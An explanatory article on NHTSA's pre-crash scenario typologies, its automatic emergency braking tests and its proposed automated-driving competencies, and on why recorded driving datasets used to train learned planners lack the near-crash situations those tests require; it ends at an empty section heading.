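# NHTSA driving scenarios for testing automated vehicles and driver assistance, and why recorded driving data lack them

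## What NHTSA's scenario lists are for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US government agency that regulates vehicle safety. It sorts the country's crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, writes track tests for new cars, and has begun to work out what self-driving vehicles must be able to do in traffic. Each of these efforts produces a list of driving situations. Engineers can use these lists to choose tests and to check whether the recordings of real driving they use to build driving software contain those situations.

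*Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts the crashes that US police reported in 2004 and that involved at least one light vehicle (a car, SUV, van or light pickup) into 37 types. The most frequent type was "Lead Vehicle Stopped", in which a vehicle comes up behind a stopped one. It accounted for about 975,000 of 5,942,000 crashes, or roughly one in six. The count shows how often drivers failed to stop in time, but not how far each driver was from the stopped vehicle when they braked.

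A track test specifies distances and speeds for the same situation. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, a test driver heads straight for a dummy vehicle standing in the lane at a steady speed between 10 and 80 km/h. The measured run starts 5 seconds before impact would occur, which is 111 meters away at 80 km/h. The driver stays off the brake. The car must sound a warning and then brake by itself, and it fails if it touches the dummy. The test takes place in daylight on dry, nearly level pavement, with nothing else standing within 7.4 meters of either side of the car's path.

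The third version is a clip in a dataset, some seconds of camera and laser-scanner data in which a car slows for a queue at a red light and stops with a few meters to spare. No warning goes off and nobody gets hurt. A search for "stopped lead vehicle" would correctly return this clip, but it shows a driver who braked in good time. The crash row counts drivers who did not, and the driver in the track test will not either.

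### Who certifies the car

NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. According to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), the Act requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The track tests are so exacting largely because of the requirement for objective terms. In the braking test, the driver must hold the chosen speed to within 1.6 km/h and the chosen line to within 0.3 meters, so that two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result.

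NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, which is called self-certification, and the Act requires "reasonable care" in doing so. Europe instead uses type approval, in which an authority examines a model and licenses it for the market. The agency has run its own compliance tests since 1968. NHTSA (2020) restated in a Federal Register notice its long-held position that the test conditions and procedures in the standards apply to that testing. A published procedure is therefore best read as a description of how the agency will check a car. The agency may pick any speed within the stated range, so a manufacturer needs to be confident that the car complies across the whole range and cannot rely on a few rehearsed runs.

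There is little of that confidence about the braking standard. Large manufacturers must comply from September 1, 2029, but on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 1, 2031, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported. One of the agency's reasons, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026), was concern that manufacturers might be unable to self-certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them.

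### Driver assistance and automated driving

Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) warn, brake or steer while a human remains the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within stated limits. The two are usually distinguished using the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, defined by the engineering society SAE International. *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles* (Wang, 2019) reproduces SAE's wording for these levels. At Level 0 a human does all of the driving, perhaps helped by warnings or interventions. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both, while the human does everything else. From Level 3 upward the system does all of the driving. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over, a Level 4 system must handle the situation even if the human doesn't respond, and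 a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human could. Below Level 5, an ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for.

An assessment of ADAS can be narrow. The braking standard addresses crashes in which the driver brakes too little or not at all, so its tests begin with a driver making that mistake and check whether the system compensates. They also check whether the system avoids intervening when nothing is wrong. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, and the system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies.

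An ADS does the driving itself rather than backing up an inattentive driver, so it should begin slowing for the stopped vehicle long before an emergency system would step in. A last-second stop, even a successful one, would suggest that something had already gone wrong. After stopping, the ADS must decide what to do next. It should wait if the vehicle ahead is the last in a queue or a school bus with children getting off, and go around if it is a broken-down truck. Braking tests don't cover that choice because with ADAS the human driver makes it.

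### Crash types, test procedures and behavioral competencies

People often speak of "the NHTSA scenarios" as if there were one list. There are at least three sorts, and they answer different needs.

A list of crash types describes what went wrong for human drivers. The main one here is the pre-crash typology of Najm and colleagues. Each entry, called a pre-crash scenario, describes the movements of the vehicles and the critical event immediately before the crash. The typology was meant to help researchers decide which safety problems to tackle first and what systems to build to address them. An older list from General Motors, reprinted in the same report, went further into causes. In one of its rear-end entries the driver reaches for something on the floor, and in another the driver's foot misses the brake pedal, both of which are unlikely failures for a computer. General Motors also reserved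 an entry, number 101, for crashes that might not have happened without some new safety technology, acknowledging that a list drawn from past crashes will not cover every future one.

The numbers for these types come from national databases. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) records fatal crashes. The General Estimates System (GES), since replaced by the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), sampled police-reported crashes of every severity so that analysts could estimate national totals. Wang took fatal crashes from FARS and the rest from GES for the years 2011 to 2015. Both sources are needed because a crash type's share of all crashes can differ greatly from its share of deaths. Front-to-rear crashes, which include the stopped-vehicle case, accounted for 29.4 percent of police-reported crashes but only 3.8 percent of deaths. Crashes in which a vehicle left its lane accounted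 for 19.4 percent of police-reported crashes and 44.3 percent of deaths. Neither database includes crashes that nobody reported to the police, or the many occasions when a driver stopped in time.

A test procedure specifies what a vehicle must do on a track. It takes its situation from the crash types but leaves out most of the circumstances so that the test can be repeated. The 975,000 crashes with a stopped lead vehicle happened in varied weather and light, on bends and hills as well as on straight, flat roads. A car that passes the test in daylight on a straight, dry track can handle a simplified version of the most common crash in the country, but the test alone can't establish how many real crashes the car would prevent.

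Behavioral competencies are the things that an ADS must be able to do in traffic, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle. NHTSA's first framework for testing them, *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), sets out sample tests for light vehicles in which the system steers, controls speed, and detects and responds to objects and events. NHTSA has no binding version yet. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would seek comment on how to assess ADS safety. Its eventual aim is to identify competencies that the agency can test in an objective, practicable and repeatable way. Discussing the plan in July 2026, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said he wanted a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous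 vehicle behavior*).

The incidents in Stillman's article show how much competencies can differ from crash types. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Self-driving cars from several companies had also got in the way of first responders. None of the 37 crash types has a school bus, a construction zone or an emergency vehicle in its name. The reason is that a car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the event never reaches a crash database, though a regulator may still find it intolerable. Checking a test program against the crash types alone would miss all of these failures, while the competencies don't show which failures kill the most people.

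### Recorded driving and the planners that learn from it

A recorded dataset is a published collection of logs from real driving, such as nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset. The vehicle that carries the sensors is called the ego vehicle, a term also used for a vehicle under test, which NHTSA's standards call the "subject vehicle". A log typically contains the ego vehicle's position and speed several times a second, data from its cameras and laser scanners, the positions and tracks of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and often a detailed map. Some datasets leave out the raw sensor data and keep only the tracks and the map.

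Engineers use such logs to train learned planners, which are driving models that choose the ego vehicle's path. The simplest method is imitation. The developers cut the log into many short examples, each with an input x (the scene up to some moment) and an answer y (the path that the human driver then took over the next few seconds). The planner, with adjustable parameters θ, proposes a path f(x; θ), and training adjusts θ to make the average error small:

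error(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over all N examples. Two things follow from the formula. A situation that occurs in one example out of a million has a weight of one in a million, however deadly it may be, and a situation that never occurs has no weight at all. The planner may still do something sensible there, by generalizing from similar scenes, but nothing in the training has checked that it does.

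Judging whether a clip resembles a test or a crash requires a measure of danger. The most common is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course. For a car behind another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, a car traveling at speed v needs a steady deceleration of v / (2 × time to collision) to stop just short of it. At 80 km/h and 5 seconds, where the track test starts, the required deceleration is 2.2 m/s², which is ordinary braking. At 2 seconds it is 5.6 m/s², which is hard braking. At 1 second it is 11.1 m/s², slightly more than tires can deliver even on the standard's dry test surface, so the car will hit the vehicle ahead.

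The braking a driver needs also depends on speed. A car rolling toward a queue at 20 km/h with 1 second to collision needs only 2.8 m/s² of braking to stop, and drivers do this every day. A low time to collision is therefore not enough to make an event a near-crash, in which only a rapid evasive maneuver prevented a crash. Najm and Smith (2004) mapped how drivers brake and steer in the situations that lead to rear-end crashes, using a sequence of four states: low-risk driving, conflict, near-crash and crash-imminent. Ordinary recordings consist overwhelmingly of low-risk driving.

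A trained planner can be tested in open loop or closed loop. In open-loop testing, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the evaluator scores it against the log, usually by its distance from the path the human drove. The next scene then starts with the ego vehicle back where the human had driven it. In closed-loop testing, the planner's choices move the vehicle, in simulation or on a real road, and so affect the situations it has to handle next. Track tests are always closed-loop. Suppose the car is traveling at 80 km/h and the planner brakes half a second late for a stopped vehicle. In an open-loop test, this is a modest error in one or two proposed paths. In a closed-loop test, the car is now 11 meters closer to the stopped vehicle than it should be, and the planner must recover from a position the human driver was never in, so the log doesn't show how to respond.

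A planner can learn from hundreds of hours of competent driving and score well on more of the same, then face a regulator's test, or a situation on the road, that begins after competent driving has failed. Once a list of scenarios is chosen, counting them in a dataset of ordinary driving shows whether it contains the situations on which a vehicle will be judged. The effect of any gap depends on the particular planner, because a scenario absent from the data may or may not be out of distribution, meaning very different from what the model has learned.

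## Choosing the scenario list: NHTSA's pre-crash types

A list of crash types is easiest to use for setting priorities when every crash belongs to exactly one type. Two safety systems that each prevent 10 percent of crashes would together prevent about 20 percent if they acted on different crashes, but only about 10 percent if they acted on the same ones. Najm and colleagues wanted to avoid this double counting, and the shares of their 37 types add up to 100 percent.

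The 2007 typology builds on two older lists. General Motors had described 44 crashes and their causes, using 1991 national data and police reports from Michigan and North Carolina, but repeating that work with newer data took a lot of effort. The US Department of Transportation had listed 65 scenarios, mostly from database codes, but left out crashes with more than two vehicles and some uncommon kinds, such as vehicle failures. The 2007 typology also uses database codes, but it covers every police-reported crash that involves a light vehicle. Its appendix contains the full coding rules, so an analyst can recompute each scenario's share of crashes for another year.

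### How a crash gets its type

The data came from the GES crash sample for 2004. Crashes are classified mainly by three of its variables. *Accident Type* describes the crash configuration, for example a rear-end crash with a stopped vehicle ahead. *Movement Prior to Critical Event* describes what a vehicle was doing before its driver noticed the danger, or just before impact if the driver never reacted. *Critical Event* is the circumstance that made the crash imminent, such as a loss of control. Other variables are used to classify some crashes, including the traffic control device, any violation the police charged, and whether a vehicle was striking or struck.

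Many crashes fit several descriptions. A driver who loses control may run off the road, hit the car ahead or sideswipe one in the next lane. Najm and colleagues put 46 definitions in a fixed order and assigned each crash to the first one it matched. They then merged ten small or leftover categories, such as otherwise unclassified hit-and-runs, into "Other", which leaves 36 named types. Vehicle failure, loss of control and running a red light or stop sign come near the top, ahead of the definitions that describe only how the vehicles were moving, because a system for preventing loss of control must do the same thing whatever the car then hits.

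Consider an invented police report. A car enters a bend too fast on a wet road and begins to slide. Before the driver can regain control, the car runs into the back of a pickup waiting at a red light just beyond the bend. The coded record would show "negotiating a curve" as the prior movement and loss of control as the critical event. An analyst would then work down the list:

1. *No driver present.* There was a driver, so this doesn't apply.
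2. *Vehicle failure.* No tire, brake or other component failed, so this doesn't apply either.
3. *Control loss with prior vehicle action.* The driver did lose control, but following a curve is not an "action" under the rules. Slowing down, turning or changing lanes would be.
4. *Control loss without prior vehicle action.* This fits, and the analyst stops here.

The definition of a rear-end crash with a stopped lead vehicle is 27th on the list, so the analyst never reaches it. If the car had begun to slide during a lane change, the third definition would apply instead. If the driver had kept control but noticed the pickup too late, the crash would count as "Lead Vehicle Stopped". It would probably also be classified that way if the officer had written only that the car struck a stopped pickup, because the record would contain no evidence of a slide.

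The order of the definitions also affects how to read the counts. "Running Stop Sign" requires a stop sign and a coded violation charged to a driver. If the police charge nobody, the crash is usually counted as a straight-crossing or turning crash at a junction without signals. The 48,000 stop-sign crashes are therefore likely an undercount, with some of the missing crashes among the 264,000 straight-crossing and 435,000 turning crashes. "Lead Vehicle Stopped" and "Lead Vehicle Decelerating" are also closely related. In about half of the two-vehicle crashes with a stopped lead vehicle, that vehicle had slowed to a stop before the other struck it. A test program that includes one of these types should probably include the other.

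### The types and their shares

The table below arranges the 37 types under the nine group names NHTSA adopted in 2019, with two extra rows for the remainder. The first two columns of shares are percentages of the 5,942,000 crashes. The last column is the percentage of functional years lost, which combine years of life lost to deaths with years of functional capacity lost to injuries. The group totals are sums of the figures Najm and colleagues published.

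| Group (number of types) | Types, with share of crashes (%) | Group, crashes (%) | Group, years lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end (5) | Lead vehicle stopped 16.4; decelerating 7.2; at lower constant speed 3.5; accelerating 0.3; following vehicle making a maneuver 1.4 | 28.9 | 15.9 |
| Crossing paths (7) | Turning at a junction without signals 7.3; straight crossing paths without signals 4.4; running a red light 4.3; left turn across oncoming traffic with signals 3.7, without 3.2; running a stop sign 0.8; right turn at signals 0.6 | 24.3 | 25.8 |
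| Lane change, same direction (4) | Changing lanes 5.7; turning 3.7; drifting 1.6; parking 0.8 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
| Control loss (2) | Without prior action 8.9; with 1.7 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| Road departure (3) | Without prior maneuver 5.6; with 1.1; while backing up 1.1 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| Animal (2) | Without prior maneuver 5.1; with 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Opposite direction (2) | Without a maneuver 2.1; with 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
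| Pedestrian (2) | Without prior maneuver 0.7; with 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Pedalcyclist (2) | Without prior maneuver 0.4; with 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Backing into another vehicle (1) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Everything else (7) | Evasive action 0.9 and 0.2; striking an object 0.9 and 0.5; non-collision incidents such as fires 0.8; vehicle failure 0.7; other 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

The seven most frequent types make up 56 percent of crashes but only 48 percent of the years lost, and they include no pedestrian, cyclist or head-on crashes. A list of the seven types with the most years lost covers 60 percent of the years lost and includes both pedestrian and head-on crashes.

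### Ranking by harm

To rank the types by harm, Najm and colleagues first translated the injury grades that police use into a medical scale running from minor to fatal. They then gave each level a weight and added up:

harm of a type = Σ (people injured at level k) × (weight of level k)

They did this once with economic costs and once with functional years lost. In the cost version, a minor injury counts for $10,562 and a death for $977,208, so one death weighs about as much as 93 minor injuries. In the years version, the weights are 0.07 and 42.7, so one death weighs as much as 610 minor injuries. The cost version also includes $2,532 for each damaged vehicle in which nobody was hurt. Frequent, low-speed crash types therefore rank higher in the cost version.

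| Type | Rank by crashes | Rank by cost | Rank by years lost | Years lost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Control loss without prior action | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Turning at a junction without signals | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.32 |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 4 | 8 | 11 | 0.23 |
| Road departure without prior maneuver | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Animal without prior maneuver | 7 | 16 | 24 | 0.08 |
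| Straight crossing paths without signals | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Backing into another vehicle | 14 | 24 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Opposite direction without a maneuver | 15 | 7 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Pedestrian without prior maneuver | 27 | 12 | 6 | 3.7 |

Most of the movement in rank comes from differences in years lost per crash, shown in the last column. A pedestrian crash of this type leads to about fifteen times as many lost years as a crash with a stopped lead vehicle. Najm and colleagues list road departure fifth by frequency, but by their own counts it is sixth, just behind changing lanes, with 333,706 crashes against 338,309. The difference is trivial for choosing tests, but it means that only two types, not three, are in the top five on all three measures.

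Ranking similar crash types by deaths instead of by number of crashes can reverse their order. At junctions without signals, turning crashes outnumber straight-crossing crashes by 435,000 to 264,000, but they kill a much smaller share of the people involved. Applying the published fatality rates to the number of people involved attributes about 2.7 percent of deaths to turning crashes and about 6.4 percent to straight-crossing crashes. Turning crashes are plausibly less deadly because a turning car is usually moving slowly.

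These death counts come from GES, which is a weak source for deaths because it samples crashes. FARS counts every fatal crash, but at the time it lacked the accident-type and critical-event variables needed to identify the scenarios. The translation of injury grades also relied on data from 1982 to 1986. Small differences in rank between types with few deaths therefore mean little.

The operational design domain changes the ranking again. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues selected crashes from 2016 to 2020 that resembled the conditions of an urban ride-hailing service. These were urban crashes that involved a passenger vehicle and at least one road with a speed limit of 45 mph or less, excluding those in snow, ice or heavy fog. They made up 41 percent of the country's minor crashes but only 22 percent of its fatal ones. Within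 this group, about three quarters of the minor crashes were between vehicles, while crashes involving pedestrians, motorcyclists or fixed objects made up 50 to 65 percent of the serious and fatal ones. A robotaxi developer who used the national ranking would give too little attention to pedestrians and motorcyclists, and perhaps too much to rural road departures.

None of these rankings measures risk per mile, so the most common crash conditions may not be the most dangerous. Najm and colleagues found that 84 percent of crashes nationally happened in clear weather and 16 percent in adverse weather. But in a field trial with 66 drivers, only about 10 percent of the distance was driven in adverse weather, which suggests that the risk per mile is higher there. Najm and colleagues caution that this is a simple comparison of percentages.

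### Revisions since 2007

Najm and colleagues recommended updating the statistics every year, but later updates were less frequent. Najm, Ranganathan and colleagues (2013) recalculated them in *Description of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios for Safety Applications*, using GES data for 2004 to 2008. They were interested in radio systems that let cars exchange positions and warn drivers, so they analyzed only the 17 types that such systems might address: the five rear-end types, the seven crossing-path types, both opposite-direction types, and turning, changing lanes and drifting in the same direction.

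Every entry in the list of 17 involves at least two vehicles, which is sometimes convenient but makes the list a poor general checklist. It omits pedestrians, cyclists and animals, as well as control loss without prior action, the type with the most years lost in 2004. Within the 17, the five rear-end types accounted for about 20 percent of the societal cost of the target scenarios, three crossing-path types at junctions for 16 percent, and opposite-direction crashes for 12 percent. Toma, Swanson and colleagues (2014) analyzed heavy trucks separately in *Heavy Truck Pre-Crash Scenarios for Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*.

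The fuller revision, *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019), defines a new set of 36 scenarios in nine groups and uses FARS for fatal crashes alongside GES. The 2007 list also has 36 named types, not counting "Other", so the two are easy to confuse. The 2007 types account for 99.4 percent of light-vehicle crashes, while the nine groups of 2019 account for 89 percent of police-reported crashes (about 5,020,000 a year) and 94 percent of fatal ones (24,534 a year). A claim to have tested "all 36 NHTSA scenarios" therefore needs to say which year's list was used, and testing the full 2019 list would still leave out about one in nine police-reported crashes.

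The 2011–2015 figures appear to be the latest that NHTSA has published for the whole set. The raw data for an update exist. Kusano and colleagues used the 2016–2020 files, but they sorted the crashes into their own categories. The age of the figures matters more for some crash types than for others. Loss of control, for example, ranked first by cost in 2004, but its share may well be lower today because electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has since become more common. The 2019 statistics are the better choice for weighting a test set, but the 2007 report is still useful for its detailed coding rules and for comparison with older work.

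### The pedestrian scenarios

The 2007 typology has only two pedestrian types, which differ in whether the vehicle was making a maneuver such as a turn. That is enough to count crashes but not to design a test, because "without prior vehicle maneuver" can cover both a person crossing in front of a car and a person walking along the shoulder in the dark, which are different problems. The older Department of Transportation list was more detailed, with separate entries for pedestrians who cross, dart out, walk along the road, or play or work in it, and for vehicles that turn left, turn right or back up.

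Later work on automatic braking for pedestrians concentrated on four priority scenarios:

- the vehicle goes straight and the pedestrian crosses the road;
- the vehicle goes straight and the pedestrian walks along the road;
- the vehicle turns left and the pedestrian crosses;
- the vehicle turns right and the pedestrian crosses.

These four reportedly make up 90 percent of the addressable pedestrian crashes in GES and 97 percent of those in FARS. Both figures depend heavily on which crashes count as addressable. *Estimation of Potential Safety Benefits for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems* (Yanagisawa, Azeredo and colleagues), for example, covers only crashes in which a light vehicle was moving forward, hit the pedestrian with its front as the first event, and made no attempt to avoid the collision. It also narrows the four scenarios to two. A definition like that excludes a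 crash in which a driver reverses over a child in a driveway, so the crash doesn't count as a gap in coverage. Readers who want to use the 90 and 97 percent figures need to know which crashes they exclude, and *Target crashes and safety benefits estimation methodology for pedestrian crash avoidance/mitigation systems* (Yanagisawa, Swanson and Najm, 2014) is the place to start checking.

Independent crash data support putting the straight-crossing case first. In the urban ride-hailing crashes that Kusano and colleagues examined, 68 percent of fatal collisions between a passenger vehicle and a pedestrian involved a vehicle going straight and a pedestrian crossing. The most common fatal collision between a passenger vehicle and a motorcycle, at 42 percent, involved the passenger vehicle turning left across the path of an oncoming motorcycle. In the 2007 typology, this would usually fall under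 a left turn across oncoming traffic, which does not mention motorcycles, even though a motorcycle is narrower than a car and a sensor may detect it later.

### How far to trust the crash types

The coding is only as accurate as the police reports, which officers write after arriving at the crash, relying on the scene and on what people tell them. In the 2004 data, whether the driver was distracted is unknown in 42 percent of cases, and what corrective action the driver attempted is unknown in 65 percent. Najm and colleagues acknowledged that GES undercounts some scenarios because of missing or vague information.

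Their defense was to read 236 police reports from Massachusetts and try to assign each one to a type. They could place all but one, in which a car being towed sideswiped six parked cars. "Lead Vehicle Stopped" was the most common type at 17 percent, much as in the national data. Loss of control with a prior action made up 7 percent, compared with under 2 percent nationally, which is unsurprising because the reports covered September to March in a snowy state. The results show that ordinary reports contain enough information to pick a type, but not that two people would pick the same one or that the reports were right about what happened. That uncertainty is probably acceptable for the broad movements of the vehicles, but the numbers for causes, especially inattention, are much less trustworthy.

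Crashes not reported to the police are probably minor on the whole, so their absence should affect the ranking by frequency more than the ranking by years lost. Parking and backing crashes are probably undercounted for this reason. Insurance or fleet data would therefore be more useful than police reports to a developer of parking assistance, but the undercount matters little to someone concerned with deaths.

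A more serious objection for automated driving is that the list records human failures. According to the 2013 report by Najm and colleagues, a detailed national survey of crash causes found that inadequate surveillance, roughly a failure to look properly, was a factor for 55 percent of drivers, while 10 percent were fatigued and 13 percent were in conversation. An ADS doesn't get tired, and its sensors can cover several directions at once. But it may still fail to recognize what is in front of it, as Kusano and colleagues point out, and could then respond late, much like a driver looking at a phone. It will also share the road with people who still make these mistakes.

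The types therefore carry over to an ADS fairly well, because most of them describe movements rather than causes. Each type's share of crashes may not carry over, since there is no reason to expect an ADS to crash in the same proportions as human drivers. The 2007 rules also barely provide for new kinds of failure. Najm and colleagues put General Motors' category for crashes that new safety technology might cause into "Other" because they saw no practical way to count such crashes. They also excluded emergency vehicles from the light-vehicle analysis, although GES has variables that identify them.

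Sorting automated vehicles' crashes by these types is also difficult because the types don't separate the striking vehicle from the struck one. A crash is "Lead Vehicle Stopped" whether a robotaxi runs into a stopped car or a human driver runs into a robotaxi waiting at a light. The first crash suggests a fault in the ADS, while the second may involve none. A high share of rear-end crashes in a company's record could therefore mean that its vehicles brake too late or that other drivers follow them too closely. An informative study of ADS crashes has to separate striking vehicles from struck ones and, ideally, establish whether the struck vehicle braked unexpectedly.

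The main objection to using the types to build tests is that they don't specify speeds or distances. The 2007 report describes a typical case of each type with its weather, lighting and posted speed limit, but not the vehicles' actual speeds. The 2013 report partly fills this gap with data from event data recorders, which stored speed and brake use for the 5 seconds before a crash. When the vehicle ahead was slowing, 56 percent of following drivers had not braked by 1 second before impact. Among drivers who began braking 2 to 3 seconds before impact, the average deceleration was over 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²), which is hard braking. A companion report from NHTSA adds time-to-collision information to the vehicle-to-vehicle scenarios.

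These measurements support starting a braking test with a driver who does nothing, as NHTSA's track tests do. They are limited to vehicles from model years 2000 to 2007 that crashed, so they show how drivers behaved when braking failed to prevent a crash, but not how often the same behavior ended safely.

### An alternative that includes near-crashes

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo presented a different scheme at the 2023 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference. It classifies conflicts, which are situations that led to a crash or road departure, required an evasive maneuver, or brought two road users unsafely close. Near-crashes therefore go into the same categories as crashes. Each conflict has exactly two partners, one of which may be an object or the ground, so the scheme treats a pile-up as a chain of separate conflicts.

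The scheme has five layers, illustrated here with the invented crash on the wet bend. The *conflict partners* are two light vehicles. The *conflict group* is "same-direction prior circumstances", because one vehicle lost control before reaching the other. The *conflict perspective* describes each vehicle's maneuver in finer detail. The sliding car's *role* is initiator, meaning the road user whose surprising behavior created the conflict, and the waiting pickup's is responder. The *contributing factor* is a "motion plan failure", which includes traveling too fast for the conditions. Under the 2007 rules, by contrast, the type itself records the loss of control but not the stopped pickup.

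The initiator is not necessarily the party at fault. If a driver brakes suddenly for a child and a tailgater hits the car from behind, the braking driver is the initiator, but the tailgater would typically be legally at fault. This separation lets an ADS developer assess how often the vehicle creates conflicts and, separately, how well it responds to conflicts that others create. Waymo groups its collision-avoidance tests by this typology, with the ADS as the responder.

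Kusano and colleagues tried the scheme on pedestrian near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 privately owned vehicles over almost 50 million miles. They reviewed 57 events in which a crossing pedestrian initiated the conflict. In ten events, or 24 percent of those they classified, one vehicle slowed or stopped, the pedestrian started to cross, and a second vehicle traveling in the same direction passed the first. This "multiple threat" pattern made up only about 1 percent of comparable crash data. Either such situations usually end without a collision or police reports miss them, and the data don't show which. The sample is small, but a developer who relied on the crash databases alone would have little reason to test a situation that may be fairly common on multi-lane roads.

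The scheme is harder to adopt than NHTSA's. It has more than 100 conflict perspectives, and the paper presents only a selection of them. Who counts as the initiator depends on what is surprising, which Kusano and colleagues define using a statistical model of normal traffic, so another team with a different model could assign some roles differently. The scheme also comes from a company with an interest in how people classify its crashes, although that is no evidence against the categories.

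NHTSA's types make sense as the main list for most purposes, because outsiders can reproduce the counts and attach national crash shares to them. Role, type of road user and contributing factor can go in extra columns. A stopped-vehicle scenario would appear once with the ego vehicle approaching the stopped vehicle and once with the ego vehicle itself stopped, since a planner that handles the first may never have encountered the second.

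## Testing driver assistance: the scenarios in NHTSA's ratings and braking standard

A braking system can affect only some crashes, so before writing tests it helps to know which crashes each technology could affect. Wang identified these crashes for five groups of technology, using 84 scenarios built on the same principle as the pre-crash types. Wang counted a crash only if a passenger vehicle made the critical move, because these systems respond to what their own car is doing. The table gives yearly averages for 2011 to 2015, with shares of all police-reported crashes and of all road deaths.

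| Technology group | What the systems do | Crashes | Deaths | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | Warn, brake, or add to the driver's braking | 1,704,000 (29.4%) | 1,275 (3.8%) | $132 billion |
| Lane keeping | Warn or steer when the car leaves its lane | 1,126,000 (19.4%) | 14,844 (44.3%) | $232 billion |
| Blind zone | Warn or intervene during a lane change | 503,000 (8.7%) | 542 (1.6%) | $32 billion |
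| Pedestrian (and cyclist) | Brake for people ahead | 112,000 (1.9%) | 4,106 (12.3%) | $61 billion |
| Backing | Warn or brake in reverse | 149,000 (2.6%) | 74 (0.2%) | $6 billion |
| All five | | 3,593,000 (62.0%) | 20,841 (62.2%) | $463 billion |

These figures are upper limits because Wang deliberately ignored differences in sensor quality and in the speeds at which systems switch on. No real product will prevent every crash in its group. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA estimated that its automatic braking standard would save at least 360 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,381 deaths in the forward collision and pedestrian groups together. The estimate is probably lower partly because most new cars already had some form of automatic braking.

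Lane keeping would come first if these five groups were ranked by deaths, but NHTSA's only binding tests among them cover braking for vehicles and for pedestrians. This is probably because a rear-end conflict is easy to stage, since it needs only two vehicles on one straight line and has only two outcomes, contact or no contact.

### The braking tests

NHTSA tests braking in two programs. By law, a car that fails Standard No. 127 can't be sold after the compliance date. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which began in 1978, informs consumers, and no car has to pass it. NCAP awards stars for crash protection and a check mark for each driver-assistance system that meets its criteria. In its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), NHTSA set out tougher braking tests and aimed to make them compatible with the standard, so that one design could satisfy both.

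Both programs distinguish crash imminent braking, which stops the car when the driver does nothing, from dynamic brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently. To test dynamic brake support, a robot presses the brake pedal about 1 second after the car's warning.

| Situation | Standard No. 127 | NCAP, new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead stopped, driver doesn't brake | Any speed from 10 to 80 km/h | 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h |
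| Vehicle ahead stopped, driver brakes | Any speed from 70 to 100 km/h | 70, 80, 90 and 100 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead at 20 km/h, driver doesn't brake | Any speed from 40 to 80 km/h | 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead at 20 km/h, driver brakes | Any speed from 70 to 100 km/h | 70, 80, 90 and 100 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead brakes, with and without driver braking | Both at 50 or 80 km/h; any gap from 12 to 40 m; any braking from 0.3 to 0.5 g | Both at 50 or 80 km/h; gap of 12 or 40 m; braking of 0.3 or 0.5 g |
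| Pedestrian ahead | System must work above 10 and below 73 km/h | Separate check marks for day and night |
| Target | Dummy vehicle; adult and child mannequins | Dummy vehicle (the Global Vehicle Target) for the vehicle tests |
| Light | Vehicle tests in daylight (at least 2,000 lux); dark tests at 0.2 lux or less | Day and night for pedestrians |
| Pass | Warning, then no contact | Vehicle tests: warning before automatic braking, then no contact |

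The vehicle tests in NCAP consist of 34 approaches, plus a steel-plate run for each braking function to check for false alarms. The laboratory attempts each approach once, starting with the lowest speed, and a car that makes contact even once fails the whole braking assessment. Even a car with a 98 percent chance of avoiding contact on each run, independent of the others, would get through all 34 only about half the time.

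NCAP fixes the gap to a braking vehicle at 12 or 40 meters, but the standard's range lets a compliance laboratory choose 23. The laboratory may also choose any available setting for cruise control, forward collision warning and regenerative braking, so passing only on the most cautious setting isn't enough.

### The last moment to brake

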